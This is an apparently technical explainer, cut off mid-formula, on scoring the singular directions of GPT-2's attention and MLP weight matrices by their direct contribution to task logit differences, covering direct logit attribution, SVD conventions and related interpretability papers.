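# Scoring Singular Directions of a Language Model's Weights by Their Contribution to Task Logits

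## The residual stream, logits and singular value decomposition

Scoring singular directions is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a neural network's weights how the network computes its outputs. When a language model gets a task right, the technique aims to identify which directions inside its attention heads and layers pushed it towards the right answer. A direction here is a fixed pattern of numbers that part of the network can add to the model's running state, in an amount that depends on the prompt. Earlier work mostly treated each component as a single unit, establishing, for example, that head 6 in layer 9 matters for some task. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) argue that a single head or layer may carry out several separate computations, and they look for these by applying singular value decomposition, a standard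 tool of linear algebra, to its weight matrices.

### The residual stream is a sum

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and keeps a vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the experiments described below, this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position, and each layer then updates it in turn. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward block), which processes each token separately.

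Both kinds of block compute something from the vector and add the result back to it, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers interact only by reading from it and adding to it.

So the final state at the last token is just a sum. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the embedding:

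$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m$$

(Constant bias vectors come in too; the next section folds them into the matrices.)

Heads and MLPs both end with a matrix multiplication. A head computes attention weights $a_j$, which set how much it takes from each token $j$, and then writes $\sum_j a_j x_j W_{OV}$, where $x_j$ is the normalised residual stream at token $j$. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of the head's value and output matrices, maps what the head attends to into what it writes. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to get its neuron activations, then multiplies them by an output matrix.

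### From the final state to a logit difference

To turn the final state into a prediction, the model first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The model then takes the dot product of the result with each column of the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, one score for each possible next token. A softmax converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

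Given the prompt "So David is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he" and not "she". The usual measure of success on such a task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of the wrong one. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, a logit difference of $d$ means the model gives the correct token $e^d$ times the probability of the wrong one.

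Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other's also cancels whatever raises both equally. On the David prompt, some of the network's computation presumably establishes that a pronoun comes next, and the subtraction removes that contribution. However, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* points out, for a task with two names, that the comparison assumes the model will predict one of them. A model could have a large logit difference while ranking "the" above both candidates.

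In symbols, let $s$ be the standard deviation of the final state's entries and $\hat{x}$ the state after centring and division by $s$. Multiply the unembedding columns of the two answers by the learned gain, subtract the wrong one from the correct one, and call the result $r$. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \hat{x} \cdot r + \text{constant},$$

where the constant comes from biases. The vector $r$ is the readout direction. Anything in the residual stream that points along it favours the correct answer, and anything that points against it favours the wrong one.

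### Splitting the logit difference by component

Since the final state is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit difference splits into one term per component. Centring causes no trouble because it is linear. The division by $s$ is not linear, but $s$ is a single number for a given prompt, so one can run the prompt, record $s$ and hold it fixed:

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_{c} \frac{\bar{c} \cdot r}{s} + \text{constant}$$

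Here $c$ runs over the embedding, the heads and the MLPs, and $\bar{c}$ is the component's output minus its own mean. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decomposition for the logits, ignoring the normalisation. Researchers call the procedure direct logit attribution.

The terms add up exactly to the logit difference, but a term does not capture its component's full effect on the logits. The scale $s$ depends on every component, so deleting one would rescale all the others. A component also affects the logits through later layers. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits into a direct effect, which is the head's own output multiplied by the unembedding, and an indirect effect, which is everything the later layers compute after the head has written. Direct logit attribution measures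 only the direct effect.

The dot product can also be taken with a direction that doesn't represent a token. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored every head and MLP neuron in five open-weight reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters by how much it writes along directions associated with bad reasoning habits, such as working irrelevant facts into a solution. They then edited the weights of the high-scoring heads and neurons to remove that part of their output. Accuracy on problems with added distractors rose by 11.8 percentage points on average.

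### Three tasks

The experiments in later sections test GPT-2 small on three tasks. Each task has a short prompt, and the model's prediction for the next token shows whether it has solved the task.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies indirect object identification (IOI) with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the wrong answer is "John", the subject of the last clause. The prompts were generated from 15 templates and 100 first names, each one token long, so scoring a prompt needs only two logits. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. On a single prompt, a difference of that size would make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

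*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model and task. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. It is easier for the right name to outscore one other name than the whole vocabulary, and on Wang and colleagues' own prompts the model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%.

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. (It could still pass through later MLPs, so this is not quite the sum above.) Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, numbered by layer and then by head from zero, cut the logit difference most sharply, and they named these the name mover heads. Dot products gave a consistent result. The more one of these heads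 attended to a name, the further it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 *raised* the logit difference, so a head's contribution can be negative even in a model that reliably gets the answer right.

**Gendered pronouns.** This task includes the David prompt and prompts like "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", where "she" is correct. Ahmad and colleagues measured mean logit differences of 2.53 on the "he" prompts and 2.84 on the "she" prompts, with a good deal of spread around both. This task is the most convenient for scoring directions because the two candidate answers never change. One readout direction, "he" minus "she", works for every prompt, with its sign flipped when "she" is correct, whereas in IOI each pair of names has its own readout direction.

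**Greater-than.** *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit continuation above 32 is valid. The noun, here "war", comes from a list of 120. The prompts leave out years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because those years would never be split in two in ordinary text.

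When a prompt has dozens of right answers, there is no single logit difference to take. Hanna and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones, which gives a measure that runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so this measure does not split into a sum over components. Scoring directions on this task requires a linear substitute, such as the mean logit of the valid years minus the mean logit of the invalid ones, and the scores will depend somewhat on which substitute is used.

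The main direct contributors are also different here. Hanna and colleagues found that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 contributed most. When they multiplied component outputs by the unembedding, the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 boosted the years above the start year, which are the correct answers. The attention heads boosted the start year itself ("32" in the example prompt), which is a wrong answer. Their explanation is that the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which need it to work out which years are later. A score based only on direct contributions would miss most of what those heads do.

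### Singular value decomposition

Direct logit attribution gives each head or MLP one number per prompt. If a head does two things at once, the number is the sum of both effects, so a helpful effect and a harmful one can cancel. Separating the effects requires splitting the component's output into parts.

Singular value decomposition supplies one for any matrix. It expresses a matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple maps:

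$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \qquad\text{so that}\qquad xW = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x \cdot u_k)\, v_k^\top$$

for an input $x$ written as a row vector. Each term reads how much of the input lies along $u_k$, scales that amount by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $v_k$. All the $u_k$ and $v_k$ have length one. The $u_k$ are at right angles to one another, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values are never negative and run from largest to smallest. One can find them in order. The first $u$ is the unit input that the matrix stretches most, and $\sigma_1$ is the length of the output. The second is the most stretched input at right angles to the first, and so on until nothing is left to stretch.

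Each term is a singular direction, with $u_k$ as its read vector and $v_k$ as its write vector. Textbooks call these the left and right singular vectors, but which one reads the input depends on whether inputs are rows or columns, and papers differ. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* likens a term to an MLP neuron without its nonlinearity, because it detects one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output.

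A two-by-two matrix shows the whole thing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 6 \\ -3 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = 10 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $x = (1, 2)$ has a dot product of $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$ with the first read vector, so the first direction writes $10 \times 2.2 = 22$ along $(0, 1)$. Its dot product with the second read vector is $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$, so the second direction writes $-2$ along $(1, 0)$. The total is $(-2, 22)$, the same as multiplying $x$ by the matrix directly.

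Suppose the readout direction is $(1, 0)$. The first singular direction has twice the singular value of the second and produced a write eleven times as long, but it adds nothing to the logit difference for any input, because it writes at right angles to the readout direction. The second contributes $-2$ here and $+11$ when the input is $(2, -1)$. A large singular value means that the matrix can write strongly along a direction. How strongly it does so on a given prompt also depends on the input, and the effect on a given task depends on the readout direction as well.

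The same caution applies to the Eckart–Young theorem, the best-known theorem about the decomposition. It shows that keeping only the terms with the largest singular values gives the closest approximation to the matrix among all matrices of that lower rank. "Closest" refers to the matrix as a whole, so the approximation may not be the best one for a particular task, such as predicting pronouns.

### Why the directions come from matrices

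The singular directions discussed here come from the weight matrices that read from the residual stream or write to it, so they stay fixed once training ends. People sometimes loosely call them the singular directions "of the residual stream", but the stream is a single vector at each token and has no singular values. Stacking the vectors from many prompts into a matrix and decomposing it would be a form of principal component analysis. This would find the directions along which those particular prompts vary most, and different prompts would give different directions.

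The residual stream has no natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that, layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 300th entry of the vector therefore has no special meaning. Under such a rotation, the read and write vectors of each singular direction turn with everything else, while the singular values and the dot products with the input and the readout direction stay the same. Singular directions can therefore be scored consistently whichever axes are used, but they are not necessarily the units in which the model computes. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* says that a decomposition of the weights might reveal interpretable directions, but that retraining the same model could yield a completely different set.

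## How weight matrices yield candidate directions

Every weight matrix in a transformer has singular directions, but only some matrices have directions that can contribute directly to the logit difference. A direction's direct contribution depends on the dot product of its write vector with the readout direction, so the write vector must lie in the residual stream. Apart from the embedding, only the OV matrices of the attention heads and the output matrices of the MLPs write to the residual stream.

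### Which side of a matrix lies in the residual stream

Inputs here are row vectors, so a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns turns a residual stream vector into 3,072 numbers. Its read vectors have 768 entries and its write vectors have 3,072.

An OV matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768, but its rank (the number of non-zero singular values) is at most 64. This is because the head's value matrix compresses 768 entries into 64 numbers before the output matrix expands them again. Both vectors in each singular pair lie in the residual stream. The read vector picks up information from the tokens the head attends to, and the write vector adds information to the token the head attends from. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the two vectors in the same way for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

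An MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The input matrix maps the residual stream to the 3,072 neurons, and the output matrix maps the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. For an attention head, one can multiply the value and output matrices and decompose the product, but the nonlinearity rules this out for an MLP. No singular direction of an MLP therefore both reads from and writes to the residual stream. A direction that writes "he" to the stream reads from neuron activations, so finding which inputs trigger it takes further work.

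The query-key matrix, the product of a head's query and key matrices, uses the states of two tokens to compute the attention score before the softmax, which sets how strongly one token attends to the other. Both singular vectors in a pair are input directions in the residual stream, one for the attending token and the other for the token it might attend to. Because the matrix writes nothing to the residual stream, these directions make no direct contribution to the logits, although they can still have a large effect by changing what information the head takes from other tokens.

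The remaining matrix is the unembedding. Its read vectors lie in the residual stream, and its write vectors have one entry for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the unembeddings of three newer models and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight Google model, one of the most coherent lists consisted of words spelled with the long s, a letter form that printers used before the nineteenth century. Such a direction shows which tokens the model can promote together. But because the unembedding only reads the final state, its directions are part of how contributions are measured and are not candidates for scoring.

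### Folding in the biases

Heads and MLPs also add constant bias vectors, which a plain matrix product leaves out. Ahmad and colleagues include them by appending a 1 to every input and giving each matrix an extra row for the 1 to multiply. They call the results augmented matrices. For a head in GPT-2 small, with attention weights $a_j$ and normalised token states $x_j$, the output is

$$y = \Big[1,\ \sum_j a_j x_j\Big]\begin{pmatrix} b_V W_O + \tfrac{1}{12}\, b_O \\ W_V W_O \end{pmatrix}$$

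Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices, and $b_V$ and $b_O$ are their biases. The attention weights add up to one, so the value bias comes through in full wherever the head attends. The output bias belongs to the layer as a whole, and Ahmad and colleagues give each of the 12 heads an equal share. For an MLP, the bias simply becomes the top row of the matrix. The query-key matrix needs an extra row and an extra column, because the query and the key each have a bias:

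$$\begin{pmatrix} b_Q b_K^\top & b_Q W_K^\top \\ W_Q b_K^\top & W_Q W_K^\top \end{pmatrix}$$

They report a rank of 64 for the augmented query-key matrices in GPT-2 small and 65 for the augmented OV matrices. The ranks differ because the biases enter at different points. The query and key biases are added to the head's 64-dimensional query and key vectors, so the augmented query-key matrix is still the product of a 769 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 769 matrix, and its rank cannot exceed 64. The value bias is also added in 64 dimensions, so it doesn't raise the OV matrix's rank above 64 either. The output bias is added after the head maps its result back to 768 dimensions, and it generally has a component outside the directions the head could otherwise write to, which adds one to the rank.

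The decomposition spreads the bias across the singular directions. Each read vector has an entry for the constant 1, so each activation coefficient (the dot product of the input with the read vector) includes an amount that is the same on every prompt. Subtracting a direction's activation on one prompt from its activation on another cancels that amount. The directions also depend slightly on the convention for including the bias. Appending a 2 instead of a 1 and halving the extra row would leave every output unchanged but give slightly different singular vectors, as would dividing the output bias unequally among the heads.

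GPT-2 small has 144 heads with 65 directions each, which gives 9,360 OV candidates. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plots the 100 smallest singular values of both MLP matrices in all 12 layers, and the vast majority are well away from zero, so each output matrix has the full 768 directions. The 12 output matrices therefore add 9,216 candidates, for a total of 18,576 that write to the residual stream.

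| Matrix in GPT-2 small | Shape with biases | Non-zero directions | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key, per head | 769 × 769 | 64 | Reads the attending token | Reads the attended token |
| OV, per head | 769 × 768 | 65 | Reads the attended tokens | Writes to the residual stream |
| MLP input, per layer | 769 × 3,072 | up to 769 | Reads the residual stream | Writes to the neurons |
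| MLP output, per layer | 3,073 × 768 | 768 | Reads the neurons | Writes to the residual stream |
| Unembedding | 768 × 50,257 | up to 768 | Reads the final state | Writes the logits |

### Normalisation, centring and sign

Before decomposing a weight matrix, one must decide whether to include the learned gain from layer normalisation. Each head or MLP reads the state after normalisation, and one can treat the gain as part of that input or fold it into the matrix by multiplying each row by the corresponding gain. The model computes the same thing either way, but the singular directions differ, because stretching some axes more than others changes which vectors are at right angles. Two studies of the same head could therefore report different directions only because one of them folded in the gain. Ahmad and colleagues' formulas take the state after normalisation as input, so the gain stays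 outside the matrix unless one folds it in first.

Centring matters less for the scores. Because layer normalisation removes the mean, adding the same amount to all 768 entries has no effect on later layers. Subtracting the mean of each row of a writing matrix removes this part in advance. It changes no logits and reduces the number of non-zero singular values of an MLP output matrix from 768 to 767. Anyone who skips this step has to centre the write vector when calculating its contribution. Centring would be a mistake in models such as Gemma, whose normalisation does not subtract the mean.

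Subtracting the vocabulary's average token vector from every column of the unembedding shifts all logits by the same amount, so the probabilities, the logit differences and the order in which a write vector ranks tokens stay the same. But the subtraction can change the unembedding's singular directions a lot, because a large average vector could dominate the first one. Miyashita decomposed the matrices without subtracting this average, and the first singular value was 3.8 times the second in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average vector may explain part of that gap.

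*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) folds the final normalisation gain into the unembedding matrix, holds the normalisation scale fixed and centres the matrix over the vocabulary before decomposing it. The finding in its title implies that a small singular value is not enough reason to discard a direction.

Dropping singular values that are zero except for rounding error is safe. A numerical routine returns 768 singular values for an augmented OV matrix, but 703 of them are rounding error, and their singular vectors are arbitrary. When Ahmad and colleagues discarded them, the model's output distribution shifted by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of about one millionth. Across the query-key, OV and MLP matrices, about 37,000 of about 240,000 directions remain. Published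 percentages depend on which total is the denominator. For example, Ahmad and colleagues trained a mask to switch off directions that the IOI task did not need, and it switched off 91.3% of the non-zero directions, or 98.7% of all directions.

The sign of a direction is also arbitrary. Flipping both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their product unchanged:

$$(-u_k)(-v_k)^\top = u_k v_k^\top$$

The signs of each pair of singular vectors depend on the software. Flipping both vectors reverses the sign of the activation coefficient and the sign of the write vector's dot product with the readout direction, so the contribution to the logit difference stays the same. The two factors mean little separately. For example, saying that a direction has a positive activation on "he" prompts is informative only alongside the write vector from the same decomposition.

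### Reading a direction as a list of tokens

A write vector is 768 numbers with no obvious meaning. Beren Millidge and Sid Black (2022) proposed a simple way to label one. They multiply it by the unembedding, which gives one score per token, then sort the tokens by score and check whether the top of the list has a theme. A positive activation raises the logits of the tokens at the top and a negative activation raises those at the bottom, so both ends are worth reading. In layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer sibling of GPT-2 small, they found a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other.

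They also found heads whose directions each covered part of a common theme. The theme of head 22.10 was broadly reading and writing. Its second direction was associated with words about written things, its third and fourth with recordings, its fifth and sixth with journals and newspapers, and its seventh with social media, particularly Twitter. The themes in head 22.3 were mostly unrelated and included cold weather, the undead and dogs. A head's first direction was often associated only with very common words.

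Ahmad and colleagues apply the same projection to GPT-2 small and call the resulting vector of token scores a logit receptor. In head 9.7, the top tokens for the direction with the largest singular value (9.23) are "their" and "they", and those for the next direction (8.87) are "His", "his" and "He". Evidence like this led them to reject the single head as the unit of analysis. However, the two singular values are close, and singular vectors become unstable when their singular values are nearly equal.

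A task score also uses these token scores. With the final gain folded in, the dot product of a write vector with the readout direction for "he" against "she" equals the direction's score for "he" minus its score for "she". But the list shows only the most extreme of the 50,257 tokens. A direction could separate "he" from "she" quite well even if its top 20 tokens were all about something else, so picking candidates by their labels could miss useful ones.

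A good label can also mislead. The largest direction in head 11.7 has "herself", "Her" and "her" as its top tokens, and its singular value of 22.07 is well above those of the other pronoun directions that Ahmad and colleagues tabulate. But it is almost equally active on "he" and "she" prompts, so it barely distinguishes them.

### How many directions have a clear theme

Millidge and Black estimated by eye that about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in GPT-2 medium's later blocks were highly interpretable. For a more careful count, they labelled 960 directions by hand, the first 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. This threshold matches their estimate by coincidence. They rejected directions that clearly mixed several themes and generally rejected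 vague ones. The share of directions they counted as interpretable rose with depth.

Those 960 directions are unsuitable for scoring direct contributions because they come from input matrices, which read from the residual stream rather than write to it. Millidge and Black had the impression that fewer directions were clearly interpretable in the output matrices of GPT-2 medium's MLPs.

Millidge and Black also ran an automated version that covered both input and output matrices. They prompted GPT-3 to propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large, then used a second prompt to check whether the theme fitted the words. Again, about 70 to 80% of directions passed, rising from roughly 40 to 50% in early layers to 80 or 90% in late ones, with no clear difference between input and output matrices overall. The manual and automated methods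 disagreed about how interpretability changes as singular values decrease, which Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. By hand, they usually found the first direction uninterpretable, the middle ones most interpretable and the later ones less so, while the share that GPT-3 rated interpretable stayed roughly constant. They also warned that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for random-looking lists, and that its answers changed with the examples in the prompt.

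As a control, they decomposed matrices of random numbers and found no themes, so the themes are very unlikely to be an artifact of the unembedding. The control does not establish that the singular vectors are special, because random mixtures of one head's write vectors might also have produced themed lists.

Other papers replace the human judge with a formula. Miyashita takes the top 20 tokens for an unembedding direction and averages the cosine similarity between every pair of their unembedding vectors. Over the first 30 directions, this score averaged 0.39 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Some of Qwen's highest scores went to lists of Korean characters that shared a script but no meaning, so a high score does not guarantee a theme. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses kurtosis, which is high when a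 few tokens have extreme scores and the rest cluster near zero. Neurons that strongly promote a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. The method starts from one neuron's weight vector and learns rotations of it that maximise kurtosis. It therefore searches for vectors with clear labels, whereas singular value decomposition does not use the vocabulary.

### Detector-effector units

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak use the same decomposition to build Native Network Anatomy, a framework for MLPs. Its basic part is the detector-effector unit, a singular direction of an MLP weight matrix. The detector is the direction's read vector, and the effector is its write vector.

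The name makes a unit sound more self-contained than an MLP allows. In an output matrix, the effector can be labelled with tokens, but the detector is a pattern over 3,072 neurons. In an input matrix, only the detector lies in the residual stream.

Xue and Andrzejak present the units as an alternative to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and they reproduce the activations only approximately. A matrix's singular directions need no training, and together they reproduce the matrix exactly. Xue and Andrzejak measure what each unit contributes to a prediction with a procedure called Subspace Contribution Analysis. They report that, across the GPT-2 family, it finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than training-based methods.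 This is plausible because decomposing a matrix of this size is routine, but the speed does not show that the units are as meaningful as a sparse autoencoder's features.

### Tiled SVD

Singular value decomposition of a whole MLP output matrix produces read vectors that each generally involve all of the neurons. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, split the matrix's inputs into blocks, or tiles, and decompose each tile separately. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons per MLP and a residual stream of width 2,304. Tiles of 512 neurons divide each MLP into 18 tiles. Manvi and Tajreen keep the top two directions from each tile and record a trigger (the read vector, restricted to that tile), a write vector and a strength (the singular value) for each direction.

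A tile as wide as the whole matrix gives the ordinary decomposition, and a tile one neuron wide gives that neuron's output vector. Apart from any bias, the writes from all directions in all tiles still add up exactly to the MLP's output, so their direct contributions also add up to the MLP's direct contribution. But tiling can produce up to 9,216 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and write vectors from different tiles need not be at right angles.

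To compare methods, Manvi and Tajreen ran text from Wikipedia through the model, sampled 16,384 tokens and measured what they call full-write energy lift. For a matrix that writes $\Delta h$ at a given token, the share of energy along a unit write vector $w$ is

$$\frac{(\Delta h \cdot w)^2}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2}$$

The lift is the average share over tokens, minus the average for a random direction. They measure against the full write because measuring against the tile's own write would be meaningless for tiles one neuron wide, which can only write in one direction and so score almost 1 automatically. Each method got the same number of directions, and their mean lifts were:

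| Matrix | Layer | Tiled | Whole matrix | Single columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| MLP output | 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| MLP output | 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Attention output | 0 | 0.192 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Attention output | 12 | 0.202 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| Attention output | 25 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Tiling appears to win by a factor of eight or more in most MLP layers, but the comparison is unfair to the ordinary decomposition. Its write vectors are at right angles, so their shares of a given write cannot add up to more than 1. At the default settings each method has 36 directions for an MLP output matrix, and 36 perpendicular directions cannot average more than 1/36, or about 0.028, however well chosen they are. The tiled average of 0.122 adds up to more than 4 over 36 directions. That is possible only if the tiled write vectors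 overlap heavily and the metric counts the same energy several times. (The code also searches over tile sizes, so the exact ceiling may vary.)

A second test avoids the double counting by reconstructing each write from the best eight directions with least squares and measuring how much energy the reconstruction captures. With two directions per tile, tiled SVD beat a random set of the same size by 0.497 in the layer 12 MLP and 0.758 in that layer's attention output. Keeping more directions per tile barely helped. Manvi and Tajreen report no such reconstruction for the ordinary decomposition, so it is unclear whether tiling does better.

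Manvi and Tajreen's main result is that all 182 matrices passed, seven in each of 26 layers. The test was lenient, and the code tried several settings per matrix and kept the best one that passed. Two of the seven kinds of matrix failed in their raw form, and Manvi and Tajreen substituted versions that account for how the model uses them. A high energy lift also doesn't show that a direction matters for any particular task.

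The most useful result for token labels is from a steering test by Manvi and Tajreen. They added a write vector to the residual stream, recorded how every logit changed at the last token, and compared the changes with the scores that the unembedding assigns to that vector. In the final layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. For MLP directions in the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07, so the token list for an early MLP direction gives almost no indication of how that direction affects the model's output.

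## Calculating one direction's contribution to a task's logits

A direction's token list shows what it could write, but its direct contribution on a given prompt depends on how strongly the prompt activates it and how closely its write vector aligns with the readout direction. The contribution is the product of these quantities, scaled to logit units.

### The formula

Take one attention head and let $\nu = [1, \sum_j a_j x_j]$ be its input at the last token of the prompt. This is the average of the normalised token states, weighted by attention, with a 1 in front for the biases. Decomposing the head's OV matrix turns its output into a sum over singular directions:

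$$y = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

To find what direction $k$ adds to the logit difference, take the dot product of its term with the readout direction $r$ and divide by $s$, the scale of the final layer normalisation:

$$c_k = \frac{\sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\,(\bar v_k \cdot r)}{s}$$

Here $\bar v_k$ is the write vector minus the mean of its entries. With made-up values of 8 for the singular value, 0.5 for the activation coefficient, 0.6 for $\bar v_k \cdot r$ and 12 for $s$, the contribution is 0.2. This multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the other answer's by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22.

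The singular value and $\bar v_k \cdot r$ depend only on the weights and the choice of answers. The pronoun task always compares "he" with "she", so one can multiply these two factors once per direction and reuse the product on every prompt. The activation coefficient $\nu \cdot u_k$ and the scale $s$ vary with the prompt. In IOI the readout direction also varies, because each prompt has its own pair of names.

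Adding up the scores of all of a head's directions gives the head's own direct contribution:

$$\sum_k c_k = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\sum_k \sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\,\bar v_k\Big) \cdot r = \frac{\bar y \cdot r}{s}$$

The sum is exact if every direction uses the same $s$, the value from the unaltered run. Adding the contributions of the other heads, the MLPs, the embedding and the constant gives the model's whole logit difference. The total would be correct for any division of the OV matrix into rank-one parts, so it is a check on the arithmetic but gives no reason to prefer singular vectors.

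### The procedure

1. Choose the correct and wrong answer tokens, and build the readout direction from their unembedding columns and the final gain. Spaces matter here. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "he" with and without a leading space, and the pronoun prompts call for the one with the space.
2. Decompose each head's augmented OV matrix and each layer's augmented MLP output matrix. For every direction, compute $\sigma_k(\bar v_k \cdot r)$.
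3. Run the model on the prompt. Record the normalised token states entering each attention layer and, at the last token, the attention weights, the neuron activations and the final scale $s$. The last token is the answer position, because the model computes the next token's logits from its residual stream alone. Whatever a head writes at an earlier token can affect the answer only through later heads.
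4. Build the input to each matrix. For a head, average the normalised token states using the last token's attention weights, and put a 1 in front. For an MLP, take the layer's neuron activations at the last token, after the nonlinearity, and again put a 1 in front.
5. Take the dot product of this input with each read vector. The result is the activation coefficient.
6. Multiply each activation coefficient by the number from step 2 and divide by $s$.
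7. Add up each head's and each MLP's scores and compare the total with its directly measured contribution. Then compare the grand total with the model's logit difference.

Ahmad and colleagues compute activation coefficients the same way, at the last token, then swap them in the experiments described in the next section. After the decomposition, the procedure needs only one run of the model per prompt.

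The checks in step 7 should agree to within rounding error. A larger discrepancy usually points to inconsistent conventions, such as folding the gain into a matrix but also leaving it in the input. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a similar check on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. The states they recorded just before the unembedding reproduced the model's logits to the precision of its 16-bit arithmetic.

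### Answers with several forms

Some answers have several acceptable tokens, such as "he" and "He", or all the valid years in the greater-than task. He and colleagues cover these cases by writing the readout direction as a weighted sum of the tokens' unembedding vectors $w_t$:

$$r = \sum_t \alpha_t\, w_t$$

An ordinary logit difference gives the correct token a weight of $+1$ and the wrong one $-1$. A group contrast subtracts the mean logit of one set of tokens from the mean of another, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. When the start year is 1732, each of the 67 valid years from 33 to 99 would get a weight of $1/67$, and each of the 33 invalid ones would get $-1/33$. The weights still add up to zero, so anything that raises all logits equally cancels.

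With equal weights, a direction gets as much credit for raising the logit of a form the model would almost never produce as for raising that of the likely one. One alternative is to weight each form by its share of the group's probability on the unaltered prompt. For small changes, this weighted average tracks the group's total probability, but the readout direction then varies with the prompt.

If an answer has several tokens, each token has its own readout direction. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) score each correct token at the step where the model generates it, then average the scores over the steps.

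A few models also transform the logits after the unembedding. The Gemma-4 models replace each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps the tokens in the same order but compresses large values. In these models the scores add up to the logit difference before compression. He and colleagues left both Gemma-4 models out of their main comparison because of this step.

### Holding the final scale fixed

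The formula holds $s$ at its recorded value, as direct logit attribution does for whole components. The resulting score is not quite the amount by which the logit difference would fall if one deleted the direction's write from the final state, because the deletion would also change the scale. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) splits any change to the final state into a direct term, measured at the original scale, and an indirect term for the change in scale. Applied to a deletion, and ignoring the constant, this gives

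$$L - L' = c_k + L'\Big(\frac{s'}{s} - 1\Big)$$

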